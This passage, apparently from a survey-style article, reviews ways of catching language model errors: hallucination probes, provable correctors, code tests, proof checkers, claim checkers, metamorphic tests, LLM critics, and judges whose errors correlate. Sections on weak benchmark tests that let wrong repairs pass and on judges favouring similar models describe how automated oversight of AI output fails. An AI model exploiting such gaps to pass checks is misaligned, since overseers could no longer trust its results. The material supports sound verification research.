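A probe would do most to replace experts if developers could train it on tasks where right answers are easy to get and then use it on tasks where they aren't. Several tests suggest that this often fails. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. The collection covers question answering, summarization and a task that turns structured data into prose. For Llama-2 7B, annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of the outputs on the data task and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flagged every output on the data task and nothing else scored 0.71, close to the best published detector's 0.75.

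The published detectors may therefore have been detecting the type of task instead of the errors. When the researchers trained or tuned five methods on RAGTruth and tested them on questions from another dataset, the methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall. These experiments used older Llama models. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports less uniform results for probes that use the activations of a separate observer model. After training on RAGTruth alone, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering from another collection, but 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries, so missing training data would not explain the lower scores there.

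Changing the subject can also reduce accuracy. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested five models in six fields of knowledge, with a classifier trained on the neurons associated with hallucination in each field. In every model, the classifiers did worse in other fields, which suggests that the relevant neurons differ between fields. Changing the style of the prompt seems to matter less. In *HACK* (2025), the probes' performance fell by less than 5% when the researchers switched to a different way of provoking errors.

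These findings seem to contradict the successful transfer to medicine and mathematics. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two, arguing that a model's activations contain both broad signals of truth and signals specific to certain kinds of statement, and that an ordinary probe picks up a mixture. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as logical truth or facts within a novel, worked well on the other four.

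Probes trained on the five kinds of truth failed to detect sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, the probes detected it barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Training one probe on all the kinds of data together restored good performance, so the model's internal states did contain a usable signal. This may also explain why Obeso and colleagues, who trained on a broad range of topics, got better transfer. But broad training requires labeled examples of every important kind of error, including kinds that nobody has yet thought to collect.

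### Can a detector come with a guarantee?

*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) proves limits, known in advance, on how many errors an add-on "corrector" will miss. The corrector approves or rejects each decision of an existing classifier. It does not supply the right answer, but a rejected case can go to a person or another model.

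The corrector computes a score from the classifier's activations and rejects decisions with low scores. To set the threshold, the developer collects M examples that the classifier got wrong and chooses a value at or below which a share Δ of them fall. New errors should mostly fall there too, unless the sample was unlucky. A standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits the bad luck. The sample's distribution of scores differs from the true one by more than ε anywhere with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Mε²). It follows that, for any ε between 0 and Δ,

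P(reject, given that the decision is wrong) ≥ (Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²))

The developer can pick the ε that gives the best guarantee. With Δ = 0.9, a sample of 100 known errors guarantees that the corrector will reject at least 73% of new errors, and a sample of 1,000 raises that to 84%. A second bound guarantees that the corrector will accept a certain share of correct decisions, which matters because a corrector could catch every error by rejecting everything.

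The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the data or the number of dimensions, which suits large models. But the examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, and the developer must choose the classifier, the activations and the scoring rule without using those examples. The classifier must also choose from a finite list of labels.

Tyukin and colleagues tried the method on photographs of broken Roman pottery. They had so few examples that they used the same ones to build the scoring rule and set the threshold, which violated their own assumption. On test images, the corrector let through 58% of the errors for one type of pot and 73% for another, exceeding the bounds of 39% and 46%. They attributed this to the small number of errors, only 12 and 15 for the two types, but reusing the data may also have contributed. The corrector approved 157 of 887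 decisions, and 69% of those were right, compared with about 42% of all the classifier's decisions.

They tested no language model. The need for a finite list of labels doesn't necessarily rule out language models, because a developer could treat all answers as one class and mark each as right or wrong. The requirement that future cases resemble past ones is much harder to meet. Users bring new topics, developers update the model, and the transfer tests show that a detector's scores can become unreliable on new material. A guarantee based on history questions would not apply to drug doses. For that, the developer would need perhaps hundreds of known dosing errors, which a pharmacist may have to identify.

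### Errors that look like right answers

Tan and colleagues tested all three kinds of signal on both varying and repeated errors, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores. For the self-check, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True". They trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

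| Signal | Errors that vary between samples | Errors the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-check | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The collapse in semantic entropy's accuracy follows almost directly from how the researchers selected the repeated errors. The other declines don't, so they are more informative. Probes kept the most accuracy, which means some repeated errors still leave a trace in the activations, but a much fainter one.

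These signals are therefore most useful for catching guesses, such as a birthday or citation for which the model has no firm basis, and some calculation errors. They work poorly on falsehoods that the model learned from its training text and repeats as consistently as facts. Unsupported claims in summaries are also hard to detect. None of the 16 detectors that Li and colleagues compared reached an AUROC of 0.70 on summaries with any of the four main models. A detector of fabricated details cannot flag omissions, such as the main test missing from the answer about microphones.

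A model can behave in unwanted ways without being uncertain. For example, it can consistently mention goblins, and a probe will flag the habit only if somebody has already identified it and collected examples. When a model confidently repeats a falsehood, the most reliable evidence of the error has to come from outside the model.

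## Which errors can be caught by checking answers against tools, records and rules?

An outside check tests an answer without relying on a language model's opinion. In a simple case, a program can detect that a model has recommended a nonexistent software package by looking up the name in the public package registry. A calculator can check a sum regardless of how confident the model was, so outside checks can also catch errors that a model repeats every time.

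Someone still has to build the registry or write the rule, but a program can then check any number of answers against it.

### Running the code

A developer checks a program by writing tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. Software then runs the program on every input and compares its outputs with the correct ones. This often takes only seconds, and nobody has to read the code. Developers can also use the test results as a reward when training a model.

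Passing a test shows only that a program works on the tested inputs. Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the only test uses the list 3, 1, 2. A function that always returns the first number will pass.

Even leading benchmarks have weak tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model's repair counts as correct if it passes the tests for that problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 repairs that had passed, all by the 30 highest-ranked systems, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. According to the paper, the original tests were too weak because project developers wrote them to confirm one particular repair, whereas a benchmark needs tests that separate every right repair from every wrong one.

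Reading the code also reveals errors that tests miss. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers ran 143 test suites on code by GPT-4o, and it passed 124 of them. They then traced code by GPT-4o and two other models by hand and found mistakes in code that had passed.

Writing more tests can catch more errors in code. EvalPlus, an extended version of two older coding benchmarks, has 80 times as many tests, and pass rates on it fell by 15%, according to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025). Language models can write tests cheaply, but the same paper found that their tests concentrate on mistakes typical of models and neglect others, such as mishandling numbers too large for the computer to store. A model that writes both the program and the tests may also overlook the same case in both, such as an empty list.

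A generated test can also check the wrong thing. *SWE-Universe* (2026), a project that automatically produces coding tasks and tests, found that some of its tests didn't match the task description, so they could fail good code or pass bad code. It discarded tests that only searched a program for expected text, since a program can contain that text and still be wrong.

### Equations that have a solution

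A model has to turn a word problem into equations before a calculator can solve it. In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025) built a system called EDCIM, in which a small model, Phi-3, writes the equations and a program called SymPy tries to solve them. If EDCIM flags a possible error, it sends the problem to a larger model with the first attempt and a description of what may be wrong.

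Suppose Sarah is twice as old as her brother and their ages add up to 27. The right equations are

s = 2b
s + b = 27

and they give 18 for Sarah and 9 for her brother. If the model writes s + b = 27 and s + b = 30, no pair of ages satisfies both, so EDCIM knows that something is wrong. But if the model writes b = 2s instead of s = 2b, SymPy will calmly report that Sarah is 9 and her brother is 18. It has solved the equations correctly, but they describe a different family.

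EDCIM uses a second set of rules to catch some of these errors. The researchers listed conditions that might accompany mistakes, such as an unusually large number of equations, many multiplications, or varied answers when Phi-3 tries the same problem ten times. An algorithm then used problems with known answers to select the conditions that best identified Phi-3's errors. About 100 such problems are enough, according to the paper. A single setting controls how readily EDCIM flags an answer, and therefore how often it uses the larger model.

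These rules provide weaker evidence of an error than a failed attempt to solve the equations. Models get hard problems wrong more often, and hard problems often need more equations, but writing eight equations isn't itself a mistake. The table shows results with GPT-4o as the larger model, on algebra problems (DRAW-1K) and school word problems (GSM-8K). F1 combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r).

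| What EDCIM flags | DRAW-1K: share flagged | F1 | Final accuracy | GSM-8K: share flagged | F1 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100% | 0.40 | 91.6% | 100% | 0.65 | 84.4% |
| Unsolvable equations | 13% | 0.71 | 86.1% | 21% | 0.64 | 69.5% |
| Answers that trigger a learned rule | 28% | 0.36 | 83.5% | 31% | 0.67 | 70.2% |
| Either | 36% | 0.59 | 85.7% | 43% | 0.71 | 74.4% |

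Every version improved on Phi-3 alone, which got 75.2% of the algebra problems and 52.2% of the school problems right. Combining both kinds of check worked best on the school problems. On the algebra problems, the solvability check alone gave slightly higher accuracy with about a third as many calls to GPT-4o, so Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the combination works best doesn't hold for both sets. The learned rules alone had a lower F1 on the algebra problems than flagging every answer.

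GPT-4o would have scored 91.6% and 84.4% if it had answered all the problems itself. EDCIM's advantage is therefore its lower cost, but it has to run Phi-3 ten times per problem. GPT-4o and Phi-3 are now old, and a developer might save less with today's cheaper models. EDCIM still needs a domain expert to choose the candidate rules, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

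A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee than a set of tests. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a person or a model writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language. Lean checks that every step follows from the rules, so an accepted proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test.

The same method works for software if someone first writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must do. *SWE-Proof* (2026) supplies specifications and machine-checked proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but constructing them required a known correct solution to each task. *SWE-Proof* also tested models and identified writing the specification as the main unsolved difficulty.

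A formal statement can be well formed and still mean something different from the original. For example, the claim that n − 5 is never negative when n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) is false in ordinary arithmetic, because 3 − 5 = −2. In Lean, however, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A careless translation of the claim into Lean is therefore true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

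In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to find such mistranslations. The model takes the original statement and the Lean version, and outputs whether they match, which of 28 types of error it detected, where the error is, and a corrected statement. Some types concern the mathematics, such as confusing a bound on a quantity with a value the quantity reaches. Others concern the conditions, such as a missing restriction on a variable, or peculiarities of Lean, such as how it handles subtraction.

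To get training examples, the researchers collected 17,825 correct translations and had Claude Sonnet 4 insert errors of each suitable type. They discarded versions that Lean rejected as malformed, which left 56,673. Claude then classified each error again without relying on the first label, and 52,521 examples passed this check. No expert had to label all of these examples, but the researchers had devised the 28 error types by reviewing about 2,000 faulty translations by hand.

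On 7,030 pairs kept out of training, FormalRx had an F1 of 0.88 for deciding whether the two statements matched. That is only slightly better than the 0.86 it would have scored by flagging every pair, since about three quarters were mismatched. FormalRx did much better at naming the type of error, with an F1 of 0.71 against 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the general models in the comparison. It was only slightly ahead in locating errors (75% against 74%) and correcting them (73% against 71%), and it had the advantage of training on errors produced in the same way as those in the test.

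FormalRx performed worse on naturally occurring mistranslations. On the ConsistencyCheck collection, its F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5-mini. Only 55% of its flags were correct, so a mathematician who relied on it would have to dismiss nearly as many false alarms as she found errors. Wang and colleagues caution that such scores depend on the share of faulty statements, which was about a third in this collection.

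FormalRx is a language model, so its verdict is a judgment that could be wrong. Lean can check the proof without a language model, but it can't check whether the statement being proved matches what the person who posed the problem meant.

### Checking a text claim by claim

Prose, such as a biography, is similarly hard to check because a computer can't run it like code. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each one against a source and reports the share that the source supports.

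SAFE, a 2024 system by Wei and colleagues, extended the idea beyond biographies. If an answer about Marie Curie includes the sentence "She won it again in 1911, for chemistry", SAFE splits the sentence into separate claims and rewrites each to make sense on its own, replacing "she" with "Marie Curie" and "it" with "the Nobel Prize". It then drops claims that aren't relevant to the user's question. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes the final step, in which SAFE runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each remaining claim and a language model decides whether the results support the claim, contradict it or have no bearing on it.

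The evidence comes from outside, but a language model splits the text and reads the results, and can make mistakes at either stage. For example, it may turn "Some historians think the letter is a forgery" into "The letter is a forgery", which is a different claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) summarises work by critics who say that SAFE's relevance filter also removes many claims it should check. Those critics built a successor, VeriScore, which tries to extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

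*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduced the damage from splitting sentences by keeping them whole where possible. It maps which people, places and things each sentence links. If the links form a simple, connected pattern, it checks the whole sentence against search results. Otherwise, it checks each link and runs a new search for any link that the first results leave unresolved. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, it used about 26 model calls and 21 searches per answer, compared with 125 and 94 for SAFE.

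ElementCheck was also more accurate than SAFE, though still not very accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences a system accepts and the share of unsupported ones it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. On this measure, SAFE averaged 53.5% and ElementCheck 64.8%. With the best of five underlying models, ElementCheck reached 70.4%.

One of their experiments shows that catching errors depends heavily on the search. When a simplified version of the system searched once and used ten results per sentence, it rejected only 16% of the unsupported sentences in the largest dataset. With twenty results, the rate fell to 11%, perhaps because irrelevant text interfered. Adding a second, narrower search for the unresolved parts raised it to 52%, but the system then accepted 89% of supported sentences, down from 95%. Because roughly four fifths of all the sentences were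 supported, only about half of those it rejected were actually unsupported.

Scientific claims are even harder to check, because the evidence may be spread across a long paper instead of appearing in a search result. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on research reports written by AI systems. SAFE got 56% of the verdicts right but recognised only 41% of the supported claims, because checkers of this kind tend to reject a claim when they can't find a matching passage. The paper's own system, DeepFact-Eval, summarises whole documents and then uses follow-up questions to find details that the summaries leave out. It got 83% right with GPT-4.1, the same underlying model as SAFE, and 87% with GPT-5.

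The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval, because experts settled the final labels partly by reviewing its verdicts and evidence. DeepFact-Eval is also expensive, costing $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%.

In the same study, specialists were much better at weighing evidence that someone else had found than at finding it themselves, which is a reason to change what experts do. The researchers hid claims with known answers among those that the specialists had to check, all from reports in the specialists' own fields. Most of the hidden claims were genuine sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of these right. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI agents, they got 90.9% right.

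None of these systems can correct errors in its sources. If every available paper repeats an outdated figure, a checker will approve it, and if nobody has studied the question, there is no source to check the answer against. Huang and colleagues note that their system can't run a new experiment to find the answer.

### Asking a related question

Metamorphic testing needs neither a source nor an answer key. The tester changes a question in a way that has a predictable effect on the right answer, then compares the model's two answers. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define the rule behind such a test as

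Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs and f(x) is the model's output. Whenever the inputs have the relation Rᵢ, the outputs should have the relation Rₒ.

Suppose a tester asks a model "Which river is longer, the Rhine or the Danube?" and then asks again with the Danube first. Here Rᵢ is "the same question with the names swapped", and Rₒ is "the same answer". If the model answers "the Rhine" and then "the Danube", the tester can tell that one answer must be wrong without knowing which river is longer. The tester can also change "longer" to "shorter", in which case the answer should change.

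Suppose the model has learned that the Rhine is longer than the Danube. It answers "the Rhine" to both versions of the first question and "the Danube" when asked which is shorter. It passes both tests, although the Danube is more than twice as long.

Cho and colleagues found 191 such relations in earlier papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4 and two open models. They ran 561,267 tests, and the models broke the expected relation in 18% of them. The researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand and found that 62% were real errors. Many false alarms came from changes that distorted the input too much, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

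They used questions with known answers, so they could also count what the tests missed. In about 27% of cases, the model's original answer was wrong but the test passed. In about 10%, the original answer was wrong and the test failed. The tests therefore caught

10 / (10 + 27) ≈ 27%

of the wrong original answers. In another 11% of cases the original answer was right but the test failed. Some of these were false alarms, while others exposed errors on the altered question that the answer key alone would not have revealed.

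Metamorphic tests can also supplement claim checking. MetaRAG, covered in the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), splits an answer into claims, makes altered versions of each claim and checks these versions against the documents the model retrieved.

Anyone can write the rule that swapping the order of two rivers in a question shouldn't change the answer about which is longer. But doubling a patient's weight doubles the dose only for some drugs, so a pharmacist has to say where that rule applies.

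### Where cheap checks run out

The table lists common kinds of answer, roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Kind of answer | Outside check | What people must supply | An error that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculator or equation solver | The right sum or equations | The right answer to the wrong sum |
| Computer code | Running tests | Tests or a specification | A failure on an untested input |
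| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | A faithful formal statement | A proof of something else |
| Names, citations, software packages | Looking up a register | An up-to-date register | A real article that doesn't support the claim |
| Well-documented facts | Web search, claim by claim | Reliable sources | A mistake that the sources repeat |
| Research findings | Reading whole papers | A sound literature | A finding that later work would overturn |
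| Advice on a particular case | Partial checks only | Rules for the parts that have them | Sound facts that don't fit the case |
| Tone and style | None, until someone names the fault | A definition of the fault | Any habit that nobody has named |

A field can appear in several rows. In medicine, a program can compare a dose with the maximum in a drug database, which would catch the misplaced decimal point that the pharmacist noticed. It can't look up whether the drug was a sensible choice for a frail patient who lives alone, and physicians often disagree about such answers. In law, a database can show that a case exists, but not whether it helps the client, which is a matter of argument.

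Claim checkers, like detectors of fabricated details, can't flag omissions, so every claim in an answer can pass even if the answer leaves out the most important warning. A program can check for that warning if someone listed it as a requirement in advance. Otherwise, the only automatic option to try is using another language model to look for omissions.

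## Can one language model find another's errors?

A second language model can check answers that a calculator or register cannot, and it can detect omissions as well as false statements. Developers use such models as judges, which give an answer a score or verdict, and as critics, which describe what is wrong with it. Because judges and critics are also language models, they can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model they check.

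### How judges and critics work

A developer gives a judge the question, the answer and the criteria for a good answer, and the judge writes a verdict such as "correct" or a score from 1 to 7. In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. The order of the answers can sway the verdict, so careful researchers randomise the order. A critic writes comments, often attached to quotations from the answer. Comments are easier to check than scores. If a critic writes that a program crashes when a list is empty, someone can run the program on an empty list.

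Neither role requires a reference answer. Developers hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and sometimes it is. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Many errors can't be checked so easily. For example, a critic can notice that medical advice omits a vital warning only if it knows about the warning.

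### CriticGPT and its successors

Any chatbot can act as a critic, but further training can make it a better one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Human raters can't easily tell which of two critiques is better if they don't know where the bugs are, so OpenAI paid programmers to insert bugs into the code.

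OpenAI had programmers each add a subtle bug to a piece of ChatGPT's code, then explain the bug as if they had found it in a review. It asked them to confirm that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

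When CriticGPT reviewed a program, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × (number of passages criticised)

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which contain more real bugs and also more imaginary ones.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with programmers who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Although the programmers could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review, CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. The researchers attributed the programmers' results mainly to their shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They thought some people could surely beat the models,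 but that these programmers were typical of those OpenAI employed.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. Programmers who started from its draft and deleted comments they disagreed with wrote more complete reviews than programmers working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone.

The researchers also tried the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no critique did so in 6% of cases. Some of the difference may come from incorrect critiques that persuaded the raters.

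McAleese and colleagues suggested that models, rather than people, could plant the bugs. Researchers have since done this, for example by using Claude to produce mistranslations for training FormalRx. They have also trained critics on harder material. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a checker for university-level mathematical proofs on about 2,000 proofs that experts had annotated. Most of these were faulty, so a checker trained on them alone might have learned to reject everything. The researchers therefore had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted. The training reward depended on how well the checker's explanation matched the experts', which discouraged lucky guesses.

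In use, this checker reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds no fatal flaw in any reading. Suppose that one reading has a 50% chance of catching a given flaw and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proof. If the readings are independent, eight of them catch the flaw with probability

1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6%

but wrongly reject a sound proof with probability

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Repeated readings don't help with a flaw that the checker never recognises.

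### Finding the wrong step in a proof

In *ProcessBench* (2024), a checker reads a numbered solution to a mathematics problem and gives the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. The benchmark uses the earliest one because later steps may follow correctly from a false premise, so it is debatable whether they are wrong. It has 3,400 cases, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). In early results, general models prompted to criticise each step did better than many process reward models, which are trained to score steps.

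Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, made the task harder. They collected 200 solutions to recent competition problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps, which took more than 500 hours. The score for finding the first error is

2ab/(a + b)

where a is the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts and b is the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first wrong step. One process reward model scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 here. GPT-5 scored 69.7, and 89.5 when it only had to separate correct solutions from faulty ones. Weak checkers marked almost every step as correct. Both benchmarks use errors that models made naturally, so the drop probably reflects harder problems, subtler mistakes and stricter grading.

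Newer models still miss many errors. Kong and colleagues tested such models on 888 proofs that experts had graded. The table gives the results for four models. For the last column, another model compared each checker's explanation with the experts' analysis.

| Checker | Sound proofs accepted | Faulty proofs rejected | Faulty proofs rejected with a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
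| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The researchers selected proofs that were hard for an automatic checker to classify, so these models would probably do better on ordinary ones. But a model can be good at writing proofs without being good at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second to GPT-5.5 at proving undergraduate problems, yet it accepted most of the faulty proofs.

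If 10% of proofs are faulty and these rates hold, GPT-5.5 catches almost twice as many faulty proofs as Claude, but only about 28% of its rejections are correct, compared with 54% of Claude's. GPT-5.5 would therefore be better for choosing which proofs a mathematician should review, and Claude would be better for a system that automatically rewrites every proof it rejects.

### Knowing that something is wrong

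A checker can reject a faulty proof without identifying the flaw. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, found a similar gap in a task outside mathematics. They had GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 turn business questions, such as how a rise in marketing spending would affect profit, into specifications with named fields, such as the data to use, the change to test and the goal. Of 1,215 specifications, 578 were wrong.

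When the researchers asked models whether a specification contained an error, the answers matched the human verdict 64% of the time. People had found errors in 44% of the specifications, while the models reported errors in 64%. A checker that always answered "no error" would therefore have matched the human verdict about 56% of the time. The models did even worse at naming the type of error, and reported some types up to 23 times as often as people did.

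Gathani and colleagues therefore had people identify the errors and the models repair them. A person named the type of error, and the model that had written the specification received a description of that error, instructions for fixing it and examples of corrected specifications. This reduced the number of wrong specifications from 578 to 238 and raised the share of correct ones from 52% to 80%. Some repairs damaged neighbouring fields, producing a kind of error that hadn't appeared before.

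The procedure sent only faulty specifications for repair, so false alarms couldn't introduce errors into the 637 that were already correct. The human helper needed careful reading more than specialist training, since the task was only to compare each field with the question. The models tested are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may need less help.

### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers often plant errors so that they know exactly where each one is. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter peer-reviewed machine-learning papers so that the text no longer supported a central claim. This produced 713 pairs of papers and errors. Real errors would have been harder to collect, because retraction notices often leave out where the mistake is.

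Each checker listed the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best. It included the altered passage in its first three guesses in 19.2% of cases and in its first ten in 39.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 21.5% with ten guesses. A successful list of ten could still contain nine passages without the planted error, although some of those may have had real mistakes that the scoring didn't count. All five models in the test are about a year old or more.

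In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) compared planted errors with real ones. They analysed 234 corrections published by Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper company, and wrote software to imitate seven common types of error by swapping names, dates, quantities and other details. They asked GPT-5.4 to find both kinds of error without searching for outside information. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were much lower on the real errors than on the planted ones.

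| Errors | F1 for finding the sentence | F1 for finding the word |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in articles | 43.8% | 52.0% |
| Real newspaper errors (147 cases) | 10.6% | 16.9% |

The real cases included only errors that replacing a word or number could fix, so more complicated mistakes don't explain the gap.

Planted errors can make a detector look better than it is because they often clash with the surrounding text, which still fits the original fact. GPT-5.4 did best when it could spot an error from the context alone. It also did fairly well with wrong units and misplaced digits, which often produce absurd claims, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. In contrast, a reporter who mistakes sales for operating profit may write the whole article around that mistake. People who plant errors also tend to choose ones that software can imitate.

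Real errors have also usually passed a filter. The newspaper errors had got past both reporters and editors. A language model's own errors were probable enough for it to generate, and another model may also assign them a high probability. Claude caught 81% of the planted errors in the study of fabricated details, so it may catch a smaller share of natural ones. FormalRx also did much worse on natural mistranslations than on planted ones.

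Planted errors aren't always easier to find, though. The bugs that OpenAI's programmers planted were harder for people to spot than the natural bugs in the same study, because a rater had already noticed the natural ones. The real errors at Nikkei, by contrast, were ones that people had missed, which may explain some of the gap in the table. People wrote the Nikkei articles, in Japanese, so the gap could be larger or smaller for errors in chatbot answers.

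### When the checker makes the same mistake

Suppose that two models each err on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of items. If p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, then

P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The two models fail together on 5.5% of items, so the second model also fails on 55% of the items the first gets wrong. The table shows how quickly the protection shrinks as ρ rises.

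| Correlation between errors | Items per 1,000 on which both err | Share of the first model's errors on which the second also errs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 82% |

If the checker gives only a yes-or-no verdict and fails on one of these items, it approves a wrong answer. If it works out its own answer, it may make a different mistake, and the disagreement between the two answers could still expose the error.

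Models choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

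Judges also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On one set of 400 pairs, the judges were 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time.

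The researchers converted such correlations into an effective number of independent judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The three stronger judges were worth only 1.4. This measures how much independent evidence the votes provide, which differs from how accurate the majority is.

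Shared errors can also make a judge favour models like itself. If a judge's own answer to a question is wrong, it will mark the same answer as correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using each judge's answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when models judged free-text answers. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got only 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.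 The judges were small and medium-sized open models that are now old.

Mistakes in the answer key can exaggerate these correlations. Suppose that two models each get 5% of questions wrong, independently, and the key is wrong on 5%. If neither model ever matches the key's mistakes, each would be marked wrong on about 9.8% of questions, and both would be marked wrong on about 5.2%. The measured correlation would be 0.49, although the true correlation is zero. Kim and colleagues used questions from MMLU, and Gema and colleagues estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error.

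Hossain and colleagues checked for this by randomly changing up to 10% of their reference labels, which barely altered the correlation. But they ran this check on the ten weaker judges, which erred on more than a third of pairs. A few bad labels would matter more for judges that err on only 8%. The true correlation between the strongest judges may therefore be lower than 0.56, but finding out how much lower would require rechecking the labels.

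### Different models, tools and debate

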